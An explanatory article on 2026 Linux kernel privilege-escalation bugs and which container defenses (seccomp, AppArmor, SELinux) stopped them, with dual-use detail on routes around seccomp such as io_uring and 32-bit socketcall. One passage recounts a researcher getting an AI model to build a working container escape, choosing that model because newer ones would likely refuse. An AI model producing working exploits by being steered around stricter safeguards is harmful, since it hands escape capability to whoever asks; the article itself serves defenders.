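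Dirty Frag is a pair of bugs that Hyunwoo Kim disclosed on 7 May 2026. Either one lets an attacker alter the page cache of files they have permission only to read. No distribution had a patch ready because someone had broken the disclosure embargo (Openwall, 2026). Administrators could only remove the affected kernel modules or rely on defenses already in place.

One half, CVE-2026-43284, is in the code for ESP, a protocol that encrypts network packets. An attacker needs CAP_NET_ADMIN to reach it. Google Cloud states that containers with RuntimeDefault are unaffected because they can't call unshare to get that capability, but that containers are vulnerable if the operator has granted it to them.

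Some security vendors give a bleaker account. Sysdig wrote that any container able to open certain kinds of socket could become root on the host, and that "unconstrained" Docker containers and most Kubernetes pods could open them by default. That is true of containers without a filter, but the ESP half also requires CAP_NET_ADMIN. Edera's *Dirty Frag* says that a pod with "default seccomp" on a default EKS cluster exposes everything that Dirty Frag needs. A plain pod on a cluster like the one Edera probed apparently has no filter by default. If that is what Edera means by "default seccomp", it doesn't contradict Google.

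A third report, ShivamNayak11's *Dirty Frag*, describes a test by Declaw, a company that runs AI agents' code in small virtual machines. Its engineers ran the public exploit for the ESP half as an ordinary user in a Docker container with "seccomp on", and became root in under two seconds. According to the post, the profile allowed every system call the exploit needed. Docker's default profile does not allow unshare, so either the container used different rules, it had an extra capability, or the exploit worked some other way. The post does not name the profile, so the result can't count as a failure of the default one.

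Declaw's evidence also falls short of showing an escape. After becoming root, its engineers read the password file, the host's kernel boot parameters and some of Docker's storage paths. But a container has its own password file, and processes in a container can normally see the other two without being root. Control of the page cache could well give access to the host, but the post doesn't show that it did. In a second test, the exploit worked inside a Declaw virtual machine but didn't get out of it, because the page cache it altered belonged to the virtual machine's own kernel.

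The other half of Dirty Frag, CVE-2026-43500, is in RxRPC, a network protocol that the Andrew File System uses to share files between machines. Exploiting it requires no user namespace, according to Edera and the University of Cologne's notice to its computer users, *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag")*, so the rules on unshare and clone do not help. Docker's published table does not list RxRPC among the refused socket families, so a container could probably open an RxRPC socket.

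The exploit should fail at a later point. Hive Pro's *Dirty Frag a 2017 optimization that aged into a root exploit* describes attackers registering their own session keys through add_key, which Docker blocks. If the exploit can't avoid registering a key, the old keyring rule stops this bug just as it stopped CVE-2016-0728. Google, however, credits the seccomp profile only with stopping the ESP half. It reports that its own Container-Optimized OS is safe because it lacks the RxRPC module, and that Ubuntu nodes are vulnerable. Nobody has published a test, so the protection against the RxRPC half is plausible but unproven.

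### Red Hat's Fragnesia test

Fragnesia, CVE-2026-46300, is a separate bug in the same area of the kernel as the ESP half of Dirty Frag. Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)* credits William Bowling of V12 Security with finding it and locates it in the code that carries ESP traffic inside ordinary TCP connections. The result is again a write to the page cache. The patches for Dirty Frag did not fix it, and kernel developers released another patch on 13 May.

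Red Hat published a test of where the Fragnesia exploit stopped under different settings. Sean Rickerd, who works in technical marketing at Red Hat, ran the exploit on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. The cluster had a vulnerable kernel and SELinux enabled. Rickerd loosened OpenShift's security context constraints, the rules that control what a pod may request, in stages.

| Pod | Settings | Where the attempt stopped | What Red Hat credits |
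|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | OpenShift's defaults | Creating a user namespace | The default constraints and SELinux |
| Root | The "anyuid" constraint, running as root | Namespace operations | SELinux |
| Permissive | The "privileged" constraint, running as root, seccomp unconfined | Mapping user IDs inside the new namespace | SELinux |

The root pod represents a common compromise, in which a company runs an old application as root because it won't work otherwise. The permissive pod was about as loosely configured as Rickerd could make it without giving away control of the host. The exploit got further there because the unshare command succeeded, but SELinux then blocked it from writing the map that connects user IDs inside the namespace with IDs outside it. Without the map, according to Red Hat, the exploit could not get the capabilities it needed for the ESP code.

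Rickerd does not credit seccomp with stopping any of the three attempts, but the permissive pod gives reason to think seccomp stopped at least the first. That pod created a user namespace while SELinux was still enforcing its rules, so SELinux alone may not explain why the standard pod couldn't. Unlike a seccomp filter, a security context constraint controls what a pod may request when it starts and does not intercept its later system calls. Seccomp's role is an inference, because Red Hat doesn't name the seccomp profile of the standard or root pod, and the "privileged" constraint may also have loosened the SELinux rules.

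The test shows that seccomp wasn't needed to stop the exploit on this cluster, since SELinux stopped it without seccomp. It doesn't show whether seccomp alone would have been enough, which matters to anyone whose hosts don't run SELinux. Finding out would take one more run, with the default filter on and SELinux off. Google's advice tentatively suggests that seccomp would be enough. Google lists RuntimeDefault among "partial mitigations" for customers whose GKE nodes run Ubuntu, but reports no test.

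### CIFSwitch and the $13 breakout

CIFSwitch, CVE-2026-46243, affects the code Linux uses to connect to Windows file shares. When that code needs credentials, the kernel starts a helper program as root. Asim Manizada (2026) showed in *CIFSwitch* that an ordinary user could start the same helper through request_key, with forged details that the helper accepted as coming from the kernel. With a user namespace and a private set of mounts, the user could get the helper to run hostile code as root.

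The attack needs the kernel's file-sharing module and the cifs-utils package on the host. Manizada found that some distributions were vulnerable as shipped, including Linux Mint and the workstation version of Rocky Linux 9. Others, such as Ubuntu and Debian, became vulnerable once an administrator installed the package. Some default AppArmor and SELinux policies blocked the attack.

Docker's default profile should stop CIFSwitch at two points at least, because it refuses request_key and the calls that create the namespaces. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-005 CIFS Upcall Privilege Escalation* (2026) lists the same requirements and rates the flaw as Important in general but Low for OpenShift, where the default constraints limit what an attacker can do. TrueNAS, which makes storage systems that can also run applications in containers, was more concerned. Its *CIFSwitch (CVE-2026-46243)* warned that a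 malicious application with access to request_key could become root on the host. TrueNAS systems do not enforce AppArmor or SELinux policies, so a seccomp filter would have mattered more there than on OpenShift. TrueNAS had not finished any exploit tests when it published the warning, and Red Hat doesn't report a container test.

Rory McCune (2026), a container security specialist, soon used an AI model to obtain a working container escape based on CIFSwitch. *Do containers still contain?*, McCune's post of 3 June, describes the process. McCune didn't know enough C to investigate the bug alone, so gave the published write-up and exploit to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a single prompt asking it to investigate. The model had a tool for creating virtual machines with any kernel, which let it test its attempts. It produced a working breakout in two hours, at a cost of $13.

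McCune chose that model because later Opus models are stricter about security work and would probably have refused. The test environment was just as important, since without it a model is likely to produce an exploit that doesn't run. AI had also played a part in finding the bug, which, according to Manizada's write-up, came out of an effort to make language models better at combining facts they already have.

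McCune does not say which seccomp profile the container used, so the post is not evidence that CIFSwitch gets past the default filter. The container seems unlikely to have used Docker's default profile, because McCune says that the model worked from the published exploit, which depends on request_key, and that profile blocks the call whatever capabilities the operator grants. The container was probably unconfined or privileged, or had a custom profile that allowed more. An unconfined container would still be a realistic target, because plain Kubernetes pods normally run that way.

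### Whether a container can hold untrusted code

McCune concludes from the experiment that if a container runs an untrusted image, or if an attacker might execute code inside it, the operator should assume that the attacker can reach the host. Containers remain useful for other purposes, but McCune would no longer count on them for isolation "at all". The argument depends more on the effort needed to write an exploit than on CIFSwitch. Turning a local privilege escalation into a container escape used to take a skilled specialist some time, and for many bugs nobody did it. Now that an AI model can do it in an evening, operators can't assume they are safe because no container exploit is public.

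In a Red Hat article on the same run of bugs, Rickerd argues for layered defenses. He counts four major privilege escalations in about 14 days and expects more. In his view, companies can't patch large numbers of machines as fast as researchers publish, so they need an architecture in which relaxing one control does not defeat the others. If SELinux stops an exploit, an administrator can also install the new kernel on a normal schedule. A web server that suddenly tries to create user namespaces is a useful warning sign, and the article recommends Red Hat products that monitor for such signs.

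Each argument goes further than its evidence supports. Red Hat tested one exploit on one platform, with a layer of defense that many hosts don't have. It says the same defenses were already holding against DirtyDecrypt, a bug that appeared while Rickerd was writing, but doesn't describe a test. McCune's evidence is one breakout from a container whose settings are unknown, and the ease of producing an exploit doesn't change which calls a filter refuses. A model can try a thousand variations in two hours, but if the flaw can only be reached through request_key, all of them fail under the default profile.

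McCune's advice is nevertheless safer for people who run code from strangers. They can't know whether the filter will block the system call that leads to the next bug, and they have less time to find out if the exploit is easy to develop. Red Hat's argument is stronger for a company that runs its own applications and worries about an attacker taking one over. Such a company will keep using containers anyway, and the default filter causes it little trouble.

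In its bulletin on Dirty Frag, Google credits RuntimeDefault with stopping the ESP half and tells customers to set it on all their workloads. It also advises against treating containers as a security boundary, because breakouts are "very common", and recommends GKE Sandbox, which puts another layer between a container and the host's kernel.

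## io_uring: an interface removed from the default profile

Docker blocked the keyring calls without any particular bug in mind, but it blocked io_uring only after researchers had found a long series of bugs in it. The default profile allowed io_uring for about four years, from 2019 until around the start of 2024, so an attacker in a default container could reach those bugs.

### One queue for dozens of operations

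A program that reads a thousand small files in the ordinary way makes thousands of system calls, and each one takes time because the processor has to switch into the kernel and back. With io_uring, the program writes its requests into a queue in memory shared with the kernel, and the kernel writes the results into a second queue. The pair of queues is called a ring.

The program needs only three system calls to use a ring. It creates the ring with io_uring_setup, can register open files and other resources in advance with io_uring_register, and submits the waiting requests to the kernel with io_uring_enter. One call to io_uring_enter can submit many requests. In one mode, a kernel thread polls the queue, so the program rarely has to call io_uring_enter.

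Each request contains a code for the operation the program wants, such as reading a file, opening one or creating a socket. There are dozens of these operations, and many of them do the same work as an ordinary system call. A seccomp filter runs only on system calls, so it never sees the individual requests. Suppose a program wants a socket in the AF_VSOCK family, which Docker's profile refuses. On x86-64, the filter's record looks quite different on the two routes:

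| | Ordinary call | Through io_uring |
|---|---|---|
| Call number in the record | 41, socket | 426, io_uring_enter |
| First argument | 40, the code for AF_VSOCK | The number of the open ring |
| Second argument | The type of socket | How many requests to submit |
| Can the filter refuse this family? | Yes | Only by refusing io_uring altogether |

Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, acknowledged in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026) that tools such as Docker can do little with seccomp except disable io_uring entirely.

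Readers of the Linux news site LWN had discussed the danger in 2020. In *Comments on "Operations restrictions for io_uring"*, one reader asked whether a process could use io_uring to perform operations that its seccomp filter prohibited. Another answered that it could, but only if the filter allowed the io_uring system calls. A third, cyphar, found that Docker had begun allowing them in its profile in 2019 without much discussion of future problems. In cyphar's view this did not change Docker's policy, because the profile already permitted everything io_uring could do at the time. But cyphar thought Docker might have to reconsider as io_uring gained features.

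Linux 5.19 added an io_uring operation that creates sockets. On kernels with this operation, a seccomp profile that allows io_uring cannot enforce a ban on particular socket families. AppArmor and SELinux can still check the socket, because their checks are in kernel code that both the socket system call and io_uring use.

The same worry led the developers of Lix, a package manager that builds software in a sandbox, to block io_uring there in July 2024. *Block io_uring in the Linux sandbox* (alois31, 2024) identified no dangerous operations in io_uring at the time, but argued that kernel developers regularly add new ones and that a seccomp filter can't block individual operations.

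### Google's bounty figures

Docker said it removed io_uring from the default profile because of the number of exploitable bugs in io_uring's own code. The best-known evidence comes from a bounty program that Google started in 2020, which paid researchers to attack Google Kubernetes Engine and the Linux kernel beneath it. Google raised the maximum reward from $50,000 in 2021 to about $133,000 in August 2022.

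In June 2023, Koczka (2023) reported in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* that 60% of submissions over the preceding year had exploited io_uring. By then, Google had paid out $1.8 million in total, including around $1 million for io_uring. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defenses against common exploitation techniques used an io_uring bug.

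The 42 exploits in the title cover the whole program, but the 60% applies only to the latest year, so multiplying the two does not give the number of io_uring exploits. The sample is also small and far from random. Researchers who want a reward look where others have recently found bugs, which can inflate one component's share, so the 60% cannot be taken as io_uring's share of all kernel bugs or of real attacks. Still, skilled people with a financial incentive repeatedly exploited io_uring, which is good reason to keep it away from untrusted code.

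Google (2023) credited io_uring's developers with fixing security problems promptly, but considered the interface "safe only for use by trusted components". Google had already disabled it on its production servers and in ChromeOS. On Android, a seccomp filter kept apps from reaching it, and Google planned to use SELinux to limit access to a few system processes. Google was still investigating whether to disable it by default in GKE Autopilot.

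CVE-2023-21400, an io_uring flaw that made the kernel release the same memory twice, soon raised doubts about the Android filter. Researchers had exploited it on a Google Pixel 7, and Solar Designer, the moderator of a security mailing list, asked whether seccomp had failed to prevent this. Koczka replied, as a personal opinion, that the exploit probably started from a process with no filter. Android filters the processes it starts from Zygote, the parent of all apps, but not its system services or a developer's debugging shell. A malicious app would first have to take over one of those unfiltered processes. If Koczka is right, the exploit avoided the filter rather than defeating it, as an attack from an unconfined Kubernetes pod would.

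Later results from Google's program are less useful for judging whether io_uring has become safer. In kernelCTF, the successor to the original program, Google disables io_uring on the target that runs the latest long-term-support kernel, so exploits against that target have to use other parts of the kernel.

### CVE-2022-3910 in three containers

STAR Labs' *A new method for container escape using file-based DirtyCred* describes an escape that used one of these bugs, CVE-2022-3910, in the operation that sends messages between rings. The kernel counts the references to each open file and frees the file's record when the count reaches zero. In certain cases, this operation lowered the count without having raised it, so the kernel could free the record while io_uring was still using it. An attacker could use this to write to files they had no permission to change, including one that controls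 which program the kernel runs as root on the host.

An attacker needed only the io_uring calls to reach the bug, with no capability or user namespace. An early version of the exploit also depended on kernel features that few containers can use, but the researcher replaced them with ordinary file operations. A filter that blocked only those features would have delayed the attack but not stopped it.

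STAR Labs tried the exploit in three containers on a vulnerable Ubuntu machine. In a standard Docker container it failed with "Permission denied", because Docker's AppArmor profile blocked the final write. The exploit worked when the container was started with AppArmor turned off. It also worked in a container started with ctr, containerd's command-line tool, where it created a file on the host.

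The Docker container without AppArmor provides the best evidence about seccomp. The researcher left Docker's default filter on, and the exploit could not have started if that filter had blocked io_uring_setup. The default profile of the time evidently allowed the call, so AppArmor protected the standard container. Under the current profile, the same exploit would fail at its first io_uring call, even with AppArmor off.

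STAR Labs considers the ctr result the most realistic of the three. However, containerd's developers describe ctr as a debugging tool, and Kubernetes does not use it to start containers. On an Ubuntu node, Kubernetes would normally apply the AppArmor profile that stopped the first attempt.

### The removal

Docker removed the three calls from its default profile in pull request 46762 to Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. It did so because attackers could use io_uring's vulnerabilities to break out of containers, according to dvdksn (2026) in *docs*. Containerd's developers made the matching change to their profile in pull request 9320.

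The release notes for containerd 2.0 list the removal as a breaking change and explain that so many reported exploits involved io_uring that it "cannot be recommended as part of the default allowlist". Docker (2024) does not mention the removal in its release notes for version 25.0. The pull request's number falls among those in 25.0.0, released on 19 January 2024, and a user found io_uring blocked in 25.0.4 that March. Docker's table of blocked calls also omitted io_uring until dvdksn, responding to a request, proposed adding it in March 2026. For about two years, users whose programs failed because of the change would have found no explanation in either place.

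On Kubernetes, upgrading containerd can remove a pod's access to io_uring even if its manifest hasn't changed, provided the pod uses the RuntimeDefault profile and not an unfiltered one. Containerd's developers also use an automated test to keep the calls from being restored by accident. The test, which is included in Google's copy of the code, fails if the default profile allows any of the three io_uring calls for a container without capabilities.

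### What stopped working

*io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, filed by a user of Docker 25.0.4, asked for the calls to be restored and pointed out that the profile still allowed the aio calls, an older interface for the same kind of work. The project labeled this an enhancement request rather than a bug. Allowing aio while blocking io_uring is somewhat less inconsistent than it looks, because aio supports far fewer operations and did not produce the run of exploits that led to io_uring's removal.

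Programs that depend on io_uring may not start. In *io-uring syscalls blocked by default on containerd > 1.7.0 security profiles*, marklomas reported that Quilkin, a network proxy for game servers, crashed at startup on Ubuntu 24.04 but ran normally on 22.04. Although the title refers to containerd's profiles, the test commands used Docker, which supplies its own. The runtime's rules mattered more here than the age of the kernel, although an earlier report had assumed that the crash affected only older versions of Linux.

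Other programs can run without io_uring. The library that Node.js uses for file operations falls back to ordinary threads if the kernel doesn't allow it to create a ring. The PostgreSQL database has supported io_uring since version 18 but uses separate worker processes by default. It will start in a default container unless the administrator has selected io_uring. Lix's developers saw no problems after blocking io_uring in their build sandbox.

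Some projects have re-enabled io_uring in their own containers. Osmocom, which develops open-source software for mobile phone networks, needed it for testing. In *seccomp_profile*, osmith copied Docker's 850-line profile into the project so that the next patch could allow the three io_uring calls again. osmith later did the same with the profile from Podman, another container tool.

This is much safer than running the tests unconfined, because the copied profile still refuses the keyring and namespace calls. But it removes the protection against io_uring bugs and can also weaken Docker's rules on socket families. Those rules, including the AF_ALG rule from May 2026, apply only to ordinary socket calls, so a container with io_uring could get around them on a kernel that supports sockets through a ring.

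Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, went further for a time. According to its release notes for version 4.42.0, it blocked io_uring in containers. Krasikov, a user on Docker's forum, tried to get around the block by running a container with seccomp unconfined, but the calls still failed, so the block must have been outside the container's own filter. Another user pointed to a build from a Docker contributor that fixed the problem.

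### A 2026 bug behind two barriers

New io_uring bugs have appeared since the removal. CVE-2026-43121 is a memory-corruption flaw in a feature that delivers incoming network data to a program's memory without copying it. According to Penligent, a security company, exposure depends on the kernel's version and build options, the network hardware, and privileges such as CAP_NET_ADMIN.

A default Docker container should be safe from this bug because it has neither io_uring access nor CAP_NET_ADMIN. The seccomp rule matters most if an operator has granted the container that capability, for instance to run a VPN. Docker's profile still blocks the container from creating a ring, so the attacker cannot reach the flawed code. This conclusion, too, comes from the rules and not from a published test.

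An administrator can disable io_uring across the whole host with a kernel setting introduced in Linux 6.6. This protects containers that run without a seccomp filter, but it also prevents trusted programs from using io_uring.

### Filtering individual operations

Axboe has been working on a way to allow some io_uring operations and refuse others. The kernel already had a basic version, but it required a program to create a ring in a disabled state, choose the permitted operations and then enable the ring. This is of little use to a container runtime, which needs to impose rules on rings that a hostile program creates later.

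In January 2026 Axboe proposed restrictions that would apply to every ring a process creates. *io_uring cBPF filter support* (Axboe, 2026), dated 6 February, is a request to merge a fuller version into Linux. That version adds small BPF programs, like those seccomp uses, that the kernel runs on individual io_uring requests.

A runtime could attach such a filter to a process before starting the container's program. According to the manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* from liburing, the library programs use to work with rings, these filters follow seccomp's rules for inheritance and installation privileges, but they apply only to rings created after the filter is installed.

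Each filter covers one type of operation. For a socket request, it can check the family, type and protocol. For a file-open request, it can check the flags and mode but not the path. If the filter returns zero, the kernel refuses the request with the error EACCES, and any other result allows it. One example in the manual uses four instructions to allow only AF_INET, the IPv4 family. A container with this filter could not open IPv6 sockets through a ring.

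By default, the kernel allows any operation that has no filter. A separate flag makes the kernel refuse those operations instead. A runtime would need that flag to block operations added in later kernels, as Docker's allowlist does for new system calls.

The new filters also avoid the race that keeps seccomp from following pointers, because the kernel copies a request's data into its own memory before running the filter on the copy. The filters can therefore check some arguments that seccomp cannot, such as those passed in a structure in memory to openat2, a newer call for opening files.

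However, the kernel has already done some work on a request by the time the io_uring filter runs. A filter that refused messages between rings would have stopped CVE-2022-3910, because that bug was in the code that carries out the operation. Attackers could still reach a bug in the code that prepares requests or creates rings. Allowing io_uring again with these filters would therefore expose more kernel code than refusing it outright. Docker's current table still lists all three calls as blocked. A runtime that allowed them would also have to ensure that its io_uring filter refused every socket family its seccomp filter refused.

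## Copy Fail: a socket type the default profile allowed

By the spring of 2026, Docker's default profile blocked io_uring, the keyring calls and the calls that create user namespaces. It still let any container open a socket in AF_ALG, an address family that few programs use. Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431, is a bug in the kernel code behind that socket. An attacker can exploit it without any capability or user namespace, so none of the layers of protection around a default container stopped the exploit.

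Researchers at Xint, a security company, disclosed the bug on 29 April with a working exploit. Xint's *Copy Fail* describes a 732-byte Python script that made an ordinary user root on all four distributions the researchers tried: Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, RHEL 10.1 and SUSE 16. The same script worked unchanged on each because, unlike many kernel exploits, it doesn't have to win a race or depend on details of one particular kernel build.

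### How a cryptography socket reaches the page cache

AF_ALG sockets give programs access to the kernel's encryption code. A program opens a socket with family number 38, chooses an algorithm, sends data and reads back the result. *Copy Fail Mitigation*, a guide for administrators, lists only a few legitimate users, such as testing tools, a rarely enabled OpenSSL option and some drivers for encryption hardware. Disk encryption, IPsec and OpenSSH normally work without AF_ALG.

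The bug came from a 2017 attempt to make encryption more efficient. A program can send a file to the socket with splice, a system call that passes references to memory pages instead of copying their contents. The socket's input list then points directly at the kernel's cached pages of the file, as LWN explains. This was harmless while the kernel wrote its output somewhere else. But kernel developers changed the code for one class of algorithms to work in place, using the same memory for input and output. Cached file pages could then end up in memory the kernel was about to write to, and one algorithm in the class uses part of that memory as scratch space. An attacker can therefore change the page cache of any file they can read, four bytes at a time. The fix undoes the 2017 change.

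Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Xint, suspected that splice might be passing cached pages to the kernel's cryptography code unsafely. According to Xint, the company's AI tool then searched all of that code in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it found.

A seccomp filter can do little about most of the system calls involved. Docker's profile allows splice, and programs need socket for every network connection. The practical choice is an argument filter that refuses socket only when its first argument, the address family, is 38. Docker's profile had an argument filter for socket, but it covered a different family.

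### From one container to the next

The public exploit alters a program that runs as root, such as su, to make an ordinary user root. When run in a container, it gives the attacker root inside that container. But the host and other containers may be reading the same cached pages, so the alteration can affect them too.

In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) shows that the exploit can change a file in several containers at once. A container's files come from a stack of image layers, and the runtime stores each layer only once per machine, even if several images with different names use it. Normally, when a container writes to a shared file, the filesystem first makes a private copy. Copy Fail bypasses the normal write process, so the filesystem makes no copy and the change appears in every container that uses the layer.

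In Im's example, one pod runs the standard Python 3.12 image and another, on the same node, runs a payments service built on that image. If an attacker in the first pod alters a cached Python module, the payments service loads the altered code. The attacker needs no rights over the service. In a shared cluster, someone with permission only to create pods could choose the same base image and request the same node. The files on disk stay the same, so tools that scan images or disks don't detect the change.

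Im also used the bug to escape from a pod on Amazon's EKS by altering the cached copy of runc. The published output is convincing evidence of an escape because the attacker's shell was in a directory that exists on the node but not inside an ordinary pod.

Similar bugs followed within weeks. The Hacker News' *DirtyDecrypt PoC Released for Linux Kernel CVE-2026-31635 LPE Vulnerability* (2026) groups Copy Fail with Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and DirtyDecrypt, all of which allow writes to the page cache. Copy Fail was the easiest of these to reach from a default Docker container, because the profile already blocked a system call that Fragnesia and both halves of Dirty Frag appear to need.

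### The block that Docker withdrew

Docker's default profile once blocked AF_ALG, before the bug existed. In *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile*, Justin Cormack (2016), then at Docker, argued that ordinary kernels still support many obsolete socket families, whose code people are less likely to audit. His change allowed only five families: Unix sockets, IPv4, IPv6, netlink (for talking to the kernel) and raw packet sockets, which also need a capability. The commit message gives AppleTalk and IPX, two old network protocols, as examples of what the rule would block. It doesn't mention AF_ALG, but the rule blocked that too because it wasn't one of the allowed families.

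Docker merged the block in January 2017, months before kernel developers introduced the Copy Fail bug. It later removed the block because of socketcall, the old 32-bit call for network operations. A program passes socketcall a number for the operation it wants, and an address in memory where the real arguments are stored. On a 64-bit PC, the filter sees the two ways of opening an AF_ALG socket like this:

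| What the filter sees | socket(38, ...) from a 64-bit program | socketcall from a 32-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | x86-64 | 32-bit x86 |
| Call number | 41 | 102 |
| First argument | 38, the code for AF_ALG | 1, the code for "create a socket" |
| Second argument | The type of socket | An address in memory, where the 38 is stored |
| Can the filter refuse only AF_ALG? | Yes | No |

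Cormack had also written rules for socketcall, but they compared its second argument, which is a memory address, with the numbers of the permitted families, so the comparison was meaningless. After someone pointed this out, Cormack's *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* restored both calls without conditions. Cormack advised users who still wanted the block to write a profile that refused all 32-bit calls and then filter the ordinary socket call.

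The revert also removed the part of the block that worked, the rule for direct calls. Had Docker kept that rule, the Copy Fail script would have failed in a default container on a 64-bit PC, because Python there normally makes the direct call. An attacker who knew about socketcall could have rewritten the exploit to use it, which would have been fairly easy for a specialist but harder for someone running a downloaded script. In 2026 Docker decided this partial protection was worth having after all.

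### The AF_VSOCK rule

Docker began filtering socket families again in December 2022, but blocked only AF_VSOCK (family 40). AF_VSOCK has no namespace, so a container that can use it may be able to talk directly to the host's virtualization software. Developers of KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes, wanted to use the family for their own traffic and asked containerd's developers to block it in ordinary containers. Van Stijn (2022) copied containerd's rule into Docker's profile.

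Docker also added the rule to its older 20.10 series, where it broke programs that used AF_VSOCK. In *Revert "seccomp"*, Bjorn Neergaard removed the rule from that series for stability but kept it in version 23.0 and later. Users of the newer versions who needed AF_VSOCK had to write a custom profile or run the container unconfined. Running unconfined is a bad option because it removes the whole filter just to allow one socket family. Neergaard hoped that a later mechanism would make such exceptions easier.

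Like the rule Docker withdrew in 2017, the new one still let a 32-bit program open an AF_VSOCK socket through socketcall. This time Docker kept the rule, but it did not close the gap until September 2026. The rule also blocked only AF_VSOCK (family 40), so programs could still open AF_ALG sockets.

### Version 29.4.2 and the 32-bit programs

Docker's developers responded to Copy Fail within about two days. The release notes for the package that contains Docker's security profiles (Moby's *Releases*) date the first change to the evening of 30 April and the second to about an hour later. Docker shipped both in version 29.4.2.

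The first change added AF_ALG to the argument filter. The old rule allowed socket if the family was not 40, but the developers couldn't simply add a second test, "not 38", to the same rule, because seccomp rules don't support that combination. Two separate rules would also have failed. A call needs to match only one allow rule, so family 38 would have passed the test for "not 40", and family 40 the test for "not 38". The developers instead used three rules:

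- allow families below 38
- allow family 39
- allow families above 40

Families 38 and 40 match none of these, so the profile's default action applies and the call fails with EPERM.

The second change blocked socketcall entirely, since the filter couldn't determine which socket family a program was requesting. The profile already refuses unlisted calls with EPERM, so runc omits any rule that returns EPERM as redundant. This is normally harmless, but libseccomp, the library that builds the filter, automatically allows socket creation through socketcall whenever a profile allows socket. An explicit rule was needed to override that permission, so the developers made socketcall return ENOSYS, the error for a call that doesn't exist, to keep runc from omitting the rule.

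Because of this automatic permission, a custom profile that leaves socketcall off its allowlist may still allow it on a 64-bit PC if the profile covers 32-bit programs and allows socket. To block socketcall, the profile has to deny it explicitly, with an error other than the default one, or leave out 32-bit programs.

The ban on socketcall in version 29.4.2 cut off the network for many 32-bit programs in containers, including SteamCMD, which people use to install game servers, and Wine, which runs Windows software. Docker (2026) explains that older versions of the C library use socketcall for all network operations on 32-bit PCs, as does any program that the Go compiler builds for those PCs, however recent it is. The developers had expected the ban to affect very few people. Linux has offered 32-bit programs a direct socket call, which a filter can check, since version 4.3, and the developers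 thought that only very old programs still used socketcall.

Users could write a profile that allowed socketcall again, but this reopened the 32-bit route to AF_ALG in that container. Docker couldn't solve the problem by refusing socketcall only in containers without 32-bit software, because a 64-bit program can also make 32-bit calls.

### Version 29.4.3 and the move to AppArmor and SELinux

On 6 May, Docker released version 29.4.3, which allowed socketcall again and moved part of the block from seccomp to AppArmor and SELinux. Both check a socket's address family when the kernel creates the socket, whichever system call the program used. Docker added one line to its default AppArmor profile to deny AF_ALG and wrote an SELinux module that does the same for containers. It kept the seccomp rule for direct socket calls as an additional defense.

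The result depends on the Docker version and on whether the host has an active Linux Security Module (LSM) with Docker's new rule:

| Docker version | AF_ALG through socket | AF_ALG through socketcall, with the LSM rule | AF_ALG through socketcall, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 29.4.2 | Allowed | Not applicable | Allowed |
| 29.4.2 | Refused | Not applicable | Refused, along with other uses of socketcall |
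| 29.4.3 and later | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

On a host without AppArmor or SELinux, upgrading from 29.4.2 to 29.4.3 therefore reopened a route to Copy Fail. Near the start of its account, Docker tells readers that they are not exposed if they have version 29.4.3 or a patched kernel. It contradicts this at the end, where it correctly acknowledges that socketcall remains open on systems without an LSM.

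Some hosts with an LSM are also exposed. On Fedora and Red Hat systems, Docker's SELinux rule takes effect only if the administrator has loaded the module and runs the Docker daemon with SELinux support turned on. The AppArmor rule doesn't apply to a container started with AppArmor disabled. Privileged containers have no seccomp filter, so even the direct call works there.

An administrator in any of these situations should install a patched kernel, which fixes the bug for every process on the host. If that has to wait and the containers don't run 32-bit software, a custom profile can block socketcall, as 29.4.2 did. The administrator can also disable the kernel module that contains the bug. Docker recommends blacklisting the module, but according to *Copy Fail Mitigation*, the kernel's module loader can still load a blacklisted module requested by name. The guide recommends a stricter setting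 that makes every such request fail. Neither setting helps on Red Hat systems, where the code is built into the kernel, so the administrator has to add a startup option and reboot.

Docker (2026) applied the same solution to AF_VSOCK in version 29.8.0, released on 3 September. New AppArmor and SELinux rules stop containers from opening these sockets through socketcall, almost four years after Docker began to block the direct socket call.

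### What is known about Kubernetes

Copy Fail was as dangerous on Kubernetes as in Docker, but there is less evidence about which settings stopped it. DevOps Daily's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail* warns that the seccomp profile most teams trust does not stop the escape, but it doesn't describe a test. Im demonstrated an escape on EKS but doesn't give the pod's seccomp setting. If it was a plain pod, it may well have been unconfined, and the result would then not show whether RuntimeDefault stops the escape.

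Docker took its 2022 socket rule from containerd, and that rule blocked only AF_VSOCK. Unless containerd's developers had since tightened their rule, a pod with RuntimeDefault on a containerd node could open an AF_ALG socket when Xint published the exploit. In that case, changing the pod from Unconfined to RuntimeDefault would have made no difference against Copy Fail, although it was good advice for Fragnesia and the ESP half of Dirty Frag.

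Red Hat's tests of Fragnesia on OpenShift don't show whether OpenShift would have stopped Copy Fail, because Fragnesia failed there when it tried to create or set up a user namespace, which Copy Fail doesn't need. SELinux could have stopped Copy Fail at the socket, but only with a policy that denies AF_ALG. Docker had to write a new module to deny it, which suggests the usual container policy allowed it.

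One published test did find a setting that stopped the exploit. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) tested the public script in rootless Podman, where an ordinary user runs the container tool and root inside the container has no special power over the host. The test was meant to check whether the machines that build software for GNOME, a Linux desktop, were safe, and the kernel blocked the script's final step to root. This is useful evidence about the script but weaker evidence about Copy Fail in general, because an attacker who wants to alter files in another container doesn't need to become root first.

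Docker's new rules did not apply to Kubernetes nodes that run containerd, so their administrators needed a custom profile to block AF_ALG sockets. Xint recommended using seccomp to block them for untrusted workloads, whether or not the kernel was patched. Im gives similar advice and lists such a rule as effective, but does not mention socketcall. Docker's experience shows that the rule is only a partial defense on a 64-bit PC where containers can make 32-bit calls.

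How an administrator adds the rule also matters. *Copy Fail Mitigation* includes a short profile that refuses AF_ALG sockets and allows every other system call. The guide rightly recommends merging this rule into Docker's default profile in production, but its Docker and Kubernetes examples use the short profile alone. One example is a cluster policy that rejects pods outside the system namespace unless they use the short profile, so it rejects even pods with RuntimeDefault.

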